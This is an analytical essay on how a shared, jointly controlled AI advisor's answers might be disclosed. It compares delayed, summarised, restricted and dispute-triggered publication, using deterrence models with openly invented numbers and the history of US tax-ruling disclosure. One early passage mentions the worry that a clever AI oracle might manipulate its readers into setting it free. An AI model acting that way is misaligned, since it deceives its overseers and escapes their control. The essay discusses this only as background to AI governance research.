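# Delayed, summarised, restricted and dispute-triggered disclosure of a shared AI advisor's answers

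## What a shared AI advisor is and why its answers pose a disclosure problem

A shared AI advisor is a question-answering AI that several states or firms, called its members, jointly control and may each consult. The operator is the body that runs the system day to day and keeps its records. Joint control settles who may train, copy or switch off the system, but not who may read an answer that one member has asked for. If all members can read every answer, none gains much by asking how to get ahead of the others, but none can ask about its own secrets without revealing them. If only the asker can read the answer, it can keep its secrets, but it can also seek an advantage over the other members without their knowing. Intermediate rules delay publication, cut the published text, restrict who may read it, or keep the answer sealed until somebody complains. No shared advisor exists yet, and hardly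 anyone has written about which rule would suit one. The positions on each rule therefore come from people who defend it in other institutions that already give authoritative answers to individual askers, such as tax authorities and the International Monetary Fund.

### An AI that only answers

Researchers in AI safety call a system of this kind an oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe it as an AI confined to a "box", with one output channel and no way to affect the world except through its answers. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares the oracle with two other designs: the genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and the sovereign, which acts on its own to pursue aims that may be long-range. A pocket calculator is a narrow oracle. With an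 oracle, people decide whether to act on the answers.

The leading AI companies have mostly moved towards agents that plan and act for themselves, but some researchers still propose oracles. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts: a model of the world that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that estimates how probable an answer to a given question is. They would train it to explain events and give it no goals to pursue. Whether anyone can build such a system is disputed. Grace reproduces an old objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that a system needs goals even to decide how to think about a question.

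Much of the writing on oracles concerns this worry and the related one that a clever oracle might manipulate its readers into setting it free. The disclosure problem would remain even if the oracle were perfectly honest. According to Grace's summary of his chapter, Bostrom points out that an oracle "might be misused, even if it works as intended".

An answer can give its holder power over others because it may contain most of what someone needs to act. Bostrom suggests that anyone worried enough about a genie (an AI that carries out commands) to confine it might as well ask it for blueprints instead of actions. Whoever holds the blueprints can then build from them. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, points out that having an idea exclusively can be profitable even for a short time, since its holder can trade on knowing before anyone else that a market-moving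 technology has become feasible. Copying also takes time and effort, so whoever had the idea first may keep an effective monopoly for a while after telling everyone. Bostrom was writing about research ideas, but both points also apply to an advisor's answers, so publishing an answer may not immediately end its first holder's head start.

Disclosing some answers also changes the things they describe. Armstrong and O'Rourke built a toy case in which a small neural network had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company earned a fixed amount if its prediction stayed hidden. If the prediction was published, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit, because investors and customers reacted to the news. A company on course for a profit of 6, with a published forecast of 6, therefore earned 7.8. The network learned only from the hidden cases, and its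 error fell to zero on those but not on the published ones. The percentages are invented and the case was meant to test a training method, so the result is not a forecast about real markets. Disclosure would also make a list of a country's military weaknesses wrong, in this case by reducing what the list describes, once the country read it and made repairs.

### What the plans for joint control leave out

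Two proposals come close to a shared advisor, and both go into some detail on who would control the system.

The more recent is the philosopher William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Intelsat was the intergovernmental organisation that set up the global satellite communications network. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. Members would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other founders 15% between them. Countries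 "in good standing", roughly those that refrain from training their own frontier models, would get a further 10%. Later joiners could buy the remaining 23%, but companies among them would get no vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, though the treaty text itself requires only the two-thirds vote. The project would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and divide them among the founders so that no country could take the system for itself. MacAskill offers all this tentatively, calling it "almost certainly off-base in the specifics".

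The draft treaty has no clause on who may see a member's questions, whether anyone logs them, or whether other members may read the replies. It does cover which company builds the model, when to deploy it, when to release the weights and who owns the intellectual property. It also gives non-members in good standing the right to buy access to models that the organisation has chosen to open up. The most relevant provision requires that the AI not be loyal to any single country or person. This would guard against a biased advisor, but it would not stop a member from asking an impartial advisor for an advantage over its neighbours.

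The plan's list of major decisions does not include disclosure. Decisions that are not on the list pass by simple majority, and the United States has 52% of the votes. Unless the founders treat disclosure as part of the decision to deploy a model, the United States could write the disclosure rule by itself, including the rule for its own questions. This would fit the plan's general design. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a relatively small number of decisions, with the United States in charge day to day.

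The historical model, Intelsat, offers little help. Its original members received financial returns, satellite service and access to technical information, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. A reply in the paper's online comments suggests that an AGI version might share only some kinds of information, such as encrypted pieces of the weights. In both versions the information is about the technology, so a member could know how every part of the system works without knowing what another member asked it.

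In the older and stricter plan, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that only one secure facility in the world be allowed to develop advanced AI, with its member states enforcing a moratorium on everyone else. Staff would work in separate compartments on hardware cut off from the internet, and could be imprisoned for breaking their non-disclosure agreements. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that proposes the same consortium, combines clearances and strict access policies with "democratic oversight" of the technology.

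Hausenloy and colleagues say the consortium could distribute its advances to all members, because passing on a scientific result costs next to nothing. But they want its research thoroughly vetted before other researchers see it, "including those from signatory countries". They admit that including more countries may directly weaken security, so they propose broad participation in the moratorium and narrow participation in the most advanced research. They think states would still join for the economic benefits and the greater safety. Their plan covers research that the consortium itself decides to do. It does not address a member that brings its own question and would prefer the others not to hear the answer.

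In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) consider a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would bring cutting-edge systems to countries without them. They warn that the collaborative might be limited in what it could share because general-purpose AI is dual-use, meaning the same system can serve peaceful and harmful ends.

### Three questions and two extremes

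Three example questions, one commercial, one defensive and one hostile, illustrate the choice of disclosure rule. In the battery question, a member asks for a cheaper battery material for its own industry. In the grid question, a member asks for the weak points of its own power grid so that it can repair them. In the military question, a member asks how to gain an undetected military edge over a fellow member.

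The military question provides the best reason for publishing every answer. An advantage that depends on the other side's ignorance is worth little if the other side reads about it, and a member that expects exposure has less reason to ask. How far publication deters such questions, and by what route, needs a separate model. A second reason, which Bostrom gives in discussing openness about AI research, is that it may reduce the chance that a small group monopolises the benefits. But publication also gives rivals the battery material that one member hoped to sell, and shows saboteurs where to attack the grid that another member asked about. Publishing the answer to the military question can spread a danger even as it removes the asker's advantage, because every reader acquires a method that may work against anyone. Bostrom, who broadly favours openness in the short term, makes an exception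 for the code of autonomous weapons and remarks that he has heard nobody call for its release.

The grid question is the best reason for keeping every answer private to the asker. A government that expects rivals to read the reply will probably not ask, and its grid will stay weak. Much of the good an advisor could do comes from answering questions like this, which involve something the asker would rather not admit. But privacy also keeps members from telling one another's harmless questions from those that seek an advantage. A member that asks only about batteries cannot prove it, and a member that suspects the others of seeking an advantage has a motive to seek one first.

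Sorting questions by subject would not remove the difficulty, because the same answer can be defensive or hostile depending on who asks for it. One country might request a list of the weak points in its grid to protect it, and a rival might request the identical list to attack it.

### The disclosure dilemma

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson offer the most useful vocabulary for this conflict in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), which studies governments that know another state has broken an international rule but hesitate to reveal it. A draft of the book's theory chapter defines sensitive information as private information whose wide circulation would let others change their behaviour in harmful ways. Carnegie and Carson concentrate on national intelligence and firms' internal data. Adaptation costs are the strategic, financial or other harm that results when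 others do change their behaviour. A disclosure dilemma arises when revealing sensitive information would help to uphold a shared rule but would also bring adaptation costs. Both effects must be present, because otherwise the state can easily decide whether to disclose.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States published its intelligence on Soviet missiles in Cuba. The disclosures won domestic support and exposed a broken Soviet pledge, but they also revealed how American intelligence worked. A CIA memorandum of March 1963 concluded that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". Secrecy claims can be harder to judge in commercial disputes. In a dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to hand over figures on its input costs, saying that disclosure would put its firms at a disadvantage. The EU could not tell whether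 South Korea was protecting a trade secret or hiding evidence against itself. Any member sharing an AI advisor would face the same suspicion if it withheld an answer on grounds of secrecy.

Carnegie and Carson note that adaptation costs disappear when others lack the means to adapt, when others would have adapted anyway, or when the information is out of date. Where the costs are real, they recommend that an international organisation act less like a conveyor belt for information and more like a bank vault, and they support this with evidence from trade, nuclear inspection and other fields.

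The concept needs some adjustment to fit an advisor. Carnegie and Carson's governments already hold the information and choose whether to disclose it. With a shared advisor, the members would set the disclosure rule beforehand and the operator would hold each answer as soon as it existed, so the asker's real choice would be whether to ask the question at all. Whether adaptation is desirable also depends on the question. When rivals copy the battery material, this harms the asker and is a reason for secrecy. When the target of the military question repairs its defences, the asker also suffers an adaptation cost, but the other members want this result. A good disclosure rule would prevent the first kind of harm and allow the second, though the members would usually have to set it without knowing which kind of question it would apply to.

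### Four rules in between

Bostrom observes that openness has several dimensions, each of which can vary in degree. Four rules limit openness in different ways. The advisor's answers can be published after a delay, published only in summary, shown only to a restricted audience, or withheld until a dispute gives cause to open them.

- Under an embargo, the operator publishes the full answer after a fixed period or a specified event.
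- Under summary release, the operator promptly publishes a shortened or edited version, with the sensitive parts removed.
- Under a compartment rule, a group of cleared members may read certain full answers that the others cannot see.
- Under dispute-triggered opening, answers stay sealed until a member makes a complaint that meets a set standard.

All four kinds of disclosure depend on an answer record, a complete, tamper-evident log of questions and answers in which any later change or deletion leaves a visible trace. Without one, an asker could replace an embarrassing answer with a harmless one during the embargo or before a dispute triggered disclosure. Nobody could check a summary against its original, and members outside a compartment would have to trust the insiders' claim to have seen everything.

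The record would also have to show which questions belong together. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that even when an oracle is limited to very short answers, outputs that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. A patient member could break the military question into twenty dull ones about materials, weather and radio. If the log filed each answer separately, it would contain all twenty without revealing the plan. Linking the answers by asker would reveal much more, including what each member worries about and is working on, so spies would try to steal that log first.

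## How publication deters, and how to measure what a partial rule keeps

A member that expects the others to read its questions has two reasons not to ask how to gain a hidden military edge over one of them. The target will soon have the same answer, so the edge will not last, and the target or its friends may retaliate. Every rule short of immediate publication can weaken these reasons, usually by different amounts.

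### Denial and punishment

The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment in work published between 1959 and 1961. Rushby (2025), in *An introduction to deterrence by denial*, quotes his argument that a state can deter without threatening punishment if it can "deny the other party any gains from the move". Snyder had in mind armies that could stop an invasion. With a shared advisor, deterrence by denial discourages a hostile question because others will get the answer too. Deterrence by punishment discourages it because others will learn of the question and respond, for instance with sanctions or by suspending the asker's access.

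Denial depends on the content of the answer. If a member has obtained a list of gaps in its neighbour's air defences, the neighbour must see the list itself, in enough detail and early enough to close the gaps before the member uses them. A notice that somebody had asked about air defences would help little. Punishment requires much less disclosure, because someone able to respond only has to recognise the question as hostile, and can do so without seeing the gaps. A one-line summary that names the asker and the subject might therefore preserve much of the punishment and almost none of the denial.

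Snyder himself warned that nobody can draw a perfectly sharp line between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment, as Yamashita notes in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. Publication is a good example, because the same page shows the target what to repair and gives it evidence against the asker.

Rushby reports that two later writers on deterrence, Michael Mazarr and Lawrence Freedman, consider denial more reliable than punishment. Yamashita's comparison, based on Snyder, suggests one reason. Punishment can do more damage, but an attacker may doubt that it will come, because the punisher has to fear retaliation. Denial does less damage but is more likely to happen, and the attacker can estimate it more easily.

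The contrast would probably be sharper for an advisor, because the operator could publish answers automatically on a date the members had fixed beforehand, whereas to punish, the members would have to agree that a question was hostile and then accept the burden of acting. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) describes a trade-off between a credible threat and the risk of escalation in coalitions that jointly own their means of retaliation. The threat is easy to believe if any one member can trigger the response, but then one member's mistake can start a conflict. Requiring unanimity lets the accused member veto the response.

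Denial can only take away what a member would have gained from the answer, so a member that tries and fails is no worse off than before. A small amount of denial may also achieve nothing. In Nakao's *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (2019), denial lowers an attacker's odds of winning and punishment raises the cost of fighting. The first units of denial barely reduce the attacker's chance of winning, because a much weaker force hardly ever beats a stronger one. Nakao concludes that weak defenders should rely on punishment alone, evenly matched ones on denial alone, and strong ones on both. Disclosure may well have a similar threshold, because a country that learns of half the gaps in its air defences is still open to attack through the other half.

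### A model with invented numbers

Suppose the operator publishes every answer in full, T months after giving it. The hostile asker's expected net gain is then

g·min(T, L) − p(1 − w)·d^T·S

The first half is the asker's gain, which is g for each month the others lack the answer, until publication or the end of the answer's useful life, L, whichever comes first. The useful life is how long an answer gives its holder an advantage over those who lack it. The second half is the punishment the asker expects. S is the size of the penalty, p is the chance that readers recognise the question as hostile, and w is the chance that the asker is by then too strong to punish. The monthly discount, d, makes a later penalty count for less. A calculating member asks only if the total is above zero, so denial deters by reducing the gain and punishment by raising the expected penalty.

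The numbers in this example are invented, and their units are arbitrary. Let g = 2, L = 24 months, p = 0.8, w = 0, d = 0.98 and S = 60. With publication after 12 months, the asker gains 24 and expects a punishment worth about 38, a net loss of about 14, so it does not ask. With publication after 24 months, it gains 48 and expects a punishment worth about 30, a net gain of about 18, so it asks. The break-even delay is about 17 months.

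Under complete secrecy, the asker would gain the full 48. A 12-month embargo removes half of that through denial, so the threat of punishment has to outweigh the other half to deter the asker. Without any punishment, the asker would still gain from asking even if the delay were only one month.

The 17-month figure moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

- Bostrom's point that copying takes time implies that the asker's advantage outlasts publication. If it lasts three months longer, the break-even delay falls to just under 15 months.
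- The formula discounts the penalty but not the gains. Discounting both at the same rate raises the break-even delay to between 19 and 20 months.
- A member that splits its question into dull-looking parts may halve the chance of recognition, from 80% to 40%. A 12-month embargo then leaves it with a net gain of about 5.
- An impatient government may discount the future by 6% a month instead of 2%. That alone is enough to make the question pay, barely, under a 12-month embargo.

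A fixed delay may also become less effective over time. In the closest recent model, *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) examines whether two powers that have agreed to pause AI development can deter each other from secretly resuming. Discovering a violation helps only if the other side still has time to act, and that time shrinks because computing power keeps growing during the pause. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a trailing country needs 12 months to catch the paused leader if it cheats at the start, 8.6 months if it cheats a year later, and 5.7 months if it cheats after two years. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover cheating is therefore fast enough in the first month but too slow a year later.

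Something similar could happen to an embargo if members learned to act on the advisor's answers more quickly. Raising the asker's monthly gain from 2 to 3 cuts the break-even delay from 17 months to about 12.5. Members that had agreed on a 15-month embargo would then need to shorten it, and those with the most to gain from hostile questions would have a reason to object.

### Rules that reveal a question at once or never

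Some rules have no publication date. Readers of a prompt summary may see immediately that a question is hostile, or they may never notice. In the simplest case, a member that the others recognise gains nothing and bears the whole penalty, while one that escapes notice benefits from the answer for its full useful life. If p is the chance of recognition, the expected net gain is (1 − p)gL − pS. With the same invented numbers, this is 48(1 − p) − 60p, which falls below zero once p exceeds about 44%.

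The formula assumes that recognition ends the asker's gain, which is a demanding condition. It might hold if the operator immediately gave the target the full answer. If the others can only punish, the asker keeps its 48 whether or not they notice, and the chance of recognition has to exceed 80%. A rule that exposes the question but never the answer may therefore need to catch hostile questions almost twice as often.

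Yamashita cites an older condition of the same form from the political scientist Alexander George, under which deterrence is likely to succeed if p(C + R) > (1 − p)B. The probability of retaliation is p, and C, R and B are the aggressor's cost, expected damage and benefit. If C + R is 60 and B is 48, the threshold for p is again 44%.

Gan gets a lower figure, about 32%. In that example, a country gets 2.5 from keeping to the agreement, 3.2 from cheating undetected and 1.0 from cheating and being caught in time. Cheating therefore risks 1.5 to gain 0.7, and 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5) is about 32%. The hostile asker risks 60 to gain 48, a larger gain relative to the risk, so the others have to catch it more often. Gan's payoffs are also illustrative, and neither percentage estimates how much detection a real agreement would need.

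Gan also points out that deterring an act is different from being able to stop it. At the 32% threshold, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds about 68% of the time. Likewise, if readers recognised 45% of hostile questions, a member that weighed the risk would refrain, but one that asked anyway would escape recognition 55% of the time.

### The problem of decisive advantage

Punishment deters only if somebody will still be strong enough to inflict it. If there is an even chance that the asker will be too strong to punish by the time of publication (w = 0.5), the expected punishment after 12 months falls from about 38 to 19. The gain is still 24, so the 12-month embargo no longer deters. The break-even delay falls to just under 10 months. If the asker is certain to be too strong, they gain from asking under any delay, whatever the size of the penalty.

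Assuming a constant w makes long embargoes look better than they are, because an asker with more time can build up more strength. If w instead starts at zero and rises by two percentage points a month, the break-even delay falls from 17 months to a little over 13.

Delay also weakens deterrence by denial. The formula assumes the asker's gain stops at publication, but a member that has already used the answer to disarm a rival keeps its gain. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes the same point about monitoring large AI training runs: a system that finds a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information too late for it to serve as a warning.

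How much weight this deserves depends on how easily a lead becomes permanent. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as enough superiority for "complete world domination". They doubt that even building AGI first would give a country such an advantage. A single answer from an advisor that the other members can also consult seems even less likely to do so.

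But punishment can fail even if the asker does not dominate the world, because the asker only has to make punishment not worthwhile. In Gan's model, a country that discovers cheating resumes its own AI development only if the strategic value it recovers exceeds the added cost and risk. In the worked example, the value is 1.2 and the cost is 0.8, so if the cheater raised the cost by more than half, the other country would not resume development.

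RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes simulations of economic competition over AGI that fall into two patterns. In one, technology spreads and early leads fade. In the other, a modest lead compounds until the leader dominates, and a follower gets much better returns from acting while the gap is small. A year's embargo might do little harm in the first pattern, but even a short one could be damaging in the second. The simulations cover whole economies, so we cannot tell from them which pattern a particular answer would follow.

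In one case in Gan's calibration, however, the trailing country cheats and overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36-month pause, but still loses the race to build AI that surpasses top human experts, because the leader overtakes it again after restarting. The temporary lead was decisive there only if the country could use it before losing it. Whether a country could use a lead from an advisor's answer in time would vary by question. A flaw in a missile-warning system could matter within an hour, whereas a better warship design would take years to build.

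Daley adds that a country that expects a lasting lead has little reason to accept monitoring. So the member with the best chance of escaping punishment would be the most likely to oppose prompt disclosure.

### What openness costs an honest asker

Publication also harms members whose questions threaten nobody. If an answer stays commercially valuable for H months and the asker loses c for each of those months that it is public, then publication after T months loses the asker c·max(0, H − T). For the battery question, let c be 3 and H be 18, which are again invented numbers. The asker loses 54 with immediate publication, 18 with a 12-month embargo, and nothing with an embargo of 18 months or more.

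| Months until publication | Hostile asker's net gain if punishable (w = 0) | Hostile asker's net gain at even odds of being too strong (w = 0.5) | Honest asker's secrecy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −48 | −24 | 54 |
| 6 | −31 | −9 | 36 |
| 12 | −14 | +5 | 18 |
| 18 | +3 | +19 | 0 |
| 24 | +18 | +33 | 0 |

If the members trusted the first column of results, they would choose a delay just short of 17 months, which deters the hostile question and makes the honest asker lose only about 3. A shorter delay would be safer, since the threat of punishment may be weaker than they think, but the honest asker loses another 3 for each month cut from the delay.

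The trade-off is this favourable only because the commercial secret loses its value before the military one. If the battery material stayed valuable for five years, the honest asker would lose 180 under immediate publication and 144 under a 12-month embargo. The embargo would cut that loss by a fifth while giving the hostile asker a year's head start.

Arms control has a similar difficulty. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models two states, one of which may arm in secret while the other wants to be sure that it does not. Monitoring must be close enough to make cheating unattractive, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow. In the model, the two states can always reach a deal if monitoring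 reveals nothing else of military use, however tempting it is to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman illustrate this with historical cases. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that broad arms limits would have required because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses. France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement covered only large warships, which states could count through ordinary espionage. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 and obstructed inspectors because it feared the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Its refusal left other states suspecting that it was hiding weapons programmes, which contributed to the war of 2003.

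The same two requirements set a minimum and a maximum length for the embargo. Suppose the battery answer is worth 30 to the member that wants it. That member will ask only if its secrecy loss is below 30, which requires a delay of more than 8 months. Deterrence requires a delay of less than 17 months, so any embargo between these limits meets both requirements. If there is an even chance that a hostile asker will become too strong to punish, the upper limit drops to just under 10 months, leaving a range of less than 2 months. If the battery answer is also worth only 20, the lower limit rises to a little over 11 months, and no embargo meets both requirements.

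The failure would be harder to notice than in arms control. France could see that Britain had refused inspections, but when a member decides not to ask the advisor about its batteries, there is no record for the others to see, and they might think the rule was working well.

Gan's model includes the money spent on monitoring but not the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman describe. That omission would be serious for an advisor, because exposure is the main drawback of disclosure and running the log might be cheap by comparison.

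Daley hopes to ease the conflict through "filterability", which means designing a monitoring system that can confirm compliance without revealing other secrets, and letting the monitored side check what the system has revealed. He admits that nobody has shown this to work against a hostile state. A filter might be enough for deterrence by punishment, since it could tell members that a question was hostile while keeping the rest of the answer private. It cannot do the same for deterrence by denial, because the target needs the detail that the asker wants to hide in order to protect itself.

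Even with a good filter, the members would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about acceptable uncertainty. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

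### What the model leaves out

The formulas assume that nobody is falsely accused. Coe and Vaynman also assume this in their model, where a state may miss its rival's arming but never sees arming that did not happen. Readers of an advisor's log would certainly make mistakes, since defensive and hostile questions can be worded identically. If a harmless question carried a 30% chance of punishment, its asker would expect to lose about 14 from punishment alone after a 12-month delay, as much as the hostile asker's entire net loss. A member that expected punishment whatever it asked would have little reason to avoid the hostile question.

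Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study a related problem in cyberwarfare, where a defender has only an unreliable signal of who attacked it. They find that fewer false alarms strengthen deterrence, but that detecting more attacks can weaken it if the additional attackers are hard to identify. A tamper-evident log would largely settle who had asked an advisor a question, though members could still dispute why. Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender does better if it can commit in advance to a retaliation policy, though this should not always mean retaliating more after every signal. Committing in advance seems to suit an advisor's members, who could agree on penalties before anyone was under suspicion.

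The calculation also omits leaks. If a 12-month embargo had a one-in-four chance of failing on the first day, the honest asker's expected loss would rise from 18 to 27. A public leak would at least expose hostile questions sooner. A spy who read the log and kept quiet would do more damage, because the spy's government would get the answers while the other members could neither protect themselves nor punish anyone.

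Finally, the model assumes that governments weigh gains and losses rationally before they ask, which real governments may not do. Rushby cites several writers who warn against assuming this of an adversary. Governments that do weigh them may still misjudge the risk. An NSI (2024) review of research on rule-breaking reports that people respond mainly to the risk they perceive, which is often far from the real one. A member that put its chance of being recognised at 30%, when it was really 80%, would expect a net gain of about 10 under the 12-month embargo, and so would ask the advisor.

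## The case for publishing every answer after a delay

An embargo is attractive mainly because most secrets lose value with age. The member that asks the battery question needs time to file a patent and find a manufacturer, and after that publication does it much less harm. The member that asks the grid question needs time to make repairs. A hostile asker gets the same delay, but its target will read the full answer on a date the asker cannot change.

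Everyone can also check the answers once the delay is over. Members that suspect the advisor of favouring one of them can compare its replies to similar questions, and outside experts can look for errors. Publishing everything also means that no official has to decide which answers to withhold. An official who decided case by case could give in to lobbying or make an honest mistake, and the members would have trouble telling which had happened.

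The United States has used a rule of this kind for tax advice since 1976, though with some permanent deletions.

### Secret tax rulings before 1976

A company planning a merger can ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, how it will tax the deal. The reply, called a letter ruling, applies the law to the facts the company supplied. If the company described the facts correctly and relied on the ruling in good faith, the IRS will not normally revoke it retroactively.

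Until the 1970s the IRS kept these letters confidential and published only a small selection in edited form. In 1974 it issued about 2,000 private rulings on corporate reorganisations and published 25 of them, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Tax Reform Act of 1976* (1976), a report on the bill that changed the system. Only the recipient could rely on a private ruling, but the letters still showed how the IRS was thinking. A law or accounting firm with an office in Washington might keep a library of its clients' rulings and use it to advise other clients.

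Such firms could be better informed than the head of the IRS. The tax lawyer Martin Ginsburg gave an example at a hearing in November 1975, printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Public Inspection of IRS Private Letter Rulings* (1976). At a meeting of New York tax lawyers, a panel had discussed important rulings that practitioners had recently obtained, while the IRS commissioner, Donald Alexander, sat in the audience taking notes. Alexander said later that day that he had learned more about current ruling policy from the panel than in the previous six months in Washington. Ginsburg's explanation was that the IRS was busy, and that the staff who chose rulings for publication might not realise that one was new or commercially important. His account is good evidence against letting officials choose what to release, because it does not assume bad faith.

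Critics complained that the rulings amounted to secret law, and that well-connected taxpayers might be using their influence to get favourable ones. Ginsburg took the complaint about secret law seriously. He doubted the one about influence, but accepted that the public would like some assurance that the IRS was not running an "affirmative action program for the rich and powerful".

The courts forced a decision after Tax Analysts and Advocates, a non-profit, sued for rulings that the IRS had given to mining companies. In 1974 a federal appeals court held that the Freedom of Information Act covered letter rulings (the judgment is reproduced in Tax Notes' *FOIA Requires Disclosure of Letter Rulings*). A second appeals court agreed the next year, and by then the non-profit had sued for every letter ruling since July 1967.

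The IRS responded with a plan to publish rulings in full, including names, about 30 days after issuing them. In some cases it would wait up to 13 more weeks. Ginsburg thought this too harsh on businesses. He described the owner of a small company who applies for a ruling before selling its shares. If the IRS published the price and terms and the sale then fell through for an unrelated reason, competitors and new bidders would have the figures. He wanted the IRS to be able to wait until a deal was complete, and in rare cases longer.

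### The timetable in section 6110

Congress settled the matter in the Tax Reform Act of 1976, which added section 6110 to the tax code. The present timetable, set out in the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 6110*, begins when the IRS issues a ruling and mails the recipient a notice that it intends to publish the ruling.

| Days after the notice | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The recipient gets the ruling and the IRS's proposed deletions |
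| 60 | The recipient's time to ask the Tax Court for more deletions runs out |
| 75 to 90 | The IRS publishes the edited ruling |
| Up to 180 | The IRS publishes after a first postponement of up to 90 days |
| Up to 360 | The IRS publishes after a second postponement of up to 180 days |

Both postponements are for unfinished deals, and each ends early, 15 days after the IRS determines that the deal is complete. The Senate Finance Committee meant the first to be automatic once the recipient showed that the deal would not close in time. For the second, the recipient must show good cause. After that, only a court case over deletions can delay publication further.

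Before publishing, the IRS removes names and other identifying details, trade secrets, confidential commercial information, classified material and a few other things. The committee feared that taxpayers would otherwise become reluctant to ask for rulings. A detail counts as identifying if it would let someone generally knowledgeable about the relevant industry or place work out who the taxpayer was. For a steel company, that person would usually be another steel producer. For confidential sums, the committee suggested substitutes, such as $8X and $9X for $400 and $450, so that readers could still follow the reasoning.

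*Written Determinations Under Section 6110*, part of the IRS's manual for its staff lawyers, also sets out a procedure for disagreements about deletions. An IRS employee telephones the taxpayer, who then has 14 days to send further arguments. If the taxpayer does not reply, or the two sides still disagree, the IRS issues the ruling with its own choice of deletions. During the call, staff may not discuss or hint at the ruling's conclusion. An advisor's operator would need the same precaution, because otherwise a member could learn the answer while arguing about deletions, withdraw the question, and leave nothing to publish.

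Section 6110 also addresses concerns about undue influence. If an outsider contacts the IRS about a pending ruling, the published version must note the date and the kind of person who made contact, such as "Congressional", "White House" or "trade association". The Internal Revenue Service's *Communications from third parties*, a regulation under the section, covers telephone calls and meetings as well as letters, and lets anyone ask the IRS for the outsider's name. The taxpayer's name stays secret at first, but anyone may ask a court to reveal it within 36 months of publication. The court must do so if evidence in the record could reasonably support the conclusion that the taxpayer, or someone acting for it, used undue influence.

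An advisor's published answers could carry a similar note about anything that might have biased them, such as a member telephoning the operator while another member's question was pending, or an engineer changing the system's instructions that week. Readers would then know which answers to examine first.

Hiding the asker's name would suit a shared advisor less well than it suits the IRS. Congress wanted to show that the IRS treated taxpayers alike, and readers can judge that without the taxpayers' names. The members of a shared advisor also want to discourage hostile questions. Deterrence by denial would still work without the name, but members cannot punish an anonymous asker. In a group of ten, the others might guess who asked, but a guess is a poor basis for sanctions. An embargo meant to deter should therefore release the name along with the answer.

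### What officials still managed to hide

The history of section 6110 weakens the claim that an embargo leaves officials with nothing to choose. In regulations of 1977 and 1982, the Treasury excluded from disclosure any rulings that denied or revoked an organisation's tax-exempt status. The IRS published the rulings that granted exemptions, with the organisations' names, and kept the denials and revocations secret. Tax Analysts sued again. In December 2003, 26 years after the first regulation, a federal appeals court found that the regulations violated the plain language of the law (*Tax Analysts v. Internal Revenue Service*, reproduced by FindLaw). It held that the IRS must release the denials and revocations with identifying details removed.

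Other kinds of answer remain outside the rule. The United States keeps its advance pricing agreements confidential (Lederman 2023). In these, the IRS approves in advance the prices that a multinational company's subsidiaries charge one another. The 1976 committee also exempted closing agreements, which settle a taxpayer's liability for a given year, because they usually result from negotiation and may not reflect the IRS's view of the law. But the committee warned the IRS not to use closing agreements to avoid publishing what it would otherwise have issued as a ruling.

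An operator under an embargo could not withhold a single awkward answer, but it would be tempted to claim that some exchanges don't count as answers. It might class a conversation as technical support, or a long analysis as a draft. The safest definition of an answer would cover everything the advisor sends to a member, including refusals.

### When the clock runs out, and who can stop it

A fixed period is easy to enforce, but no single length suits every question. Tying publication to an event can match the reason for secrecy more closely. For example, the operator might publish the battery answer when the member files its patent, and the grid answer when the member has repaired the weak points. But the asker usually controls the event, and could leave its patent unfiled for years or one minor fault in its grid unrepaired. Section 6110 avoids this by combining an event with a fixed limit,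 so a taxpayer can delay publication until its deal closes, but not past the limit.

No event is a suitable trigger for publishing the answer to the military question. The reason for secrecy lasts until the asker has finished using the answer against the target, and by then publication is too late, so only a fixed time limit gives the target any protection.

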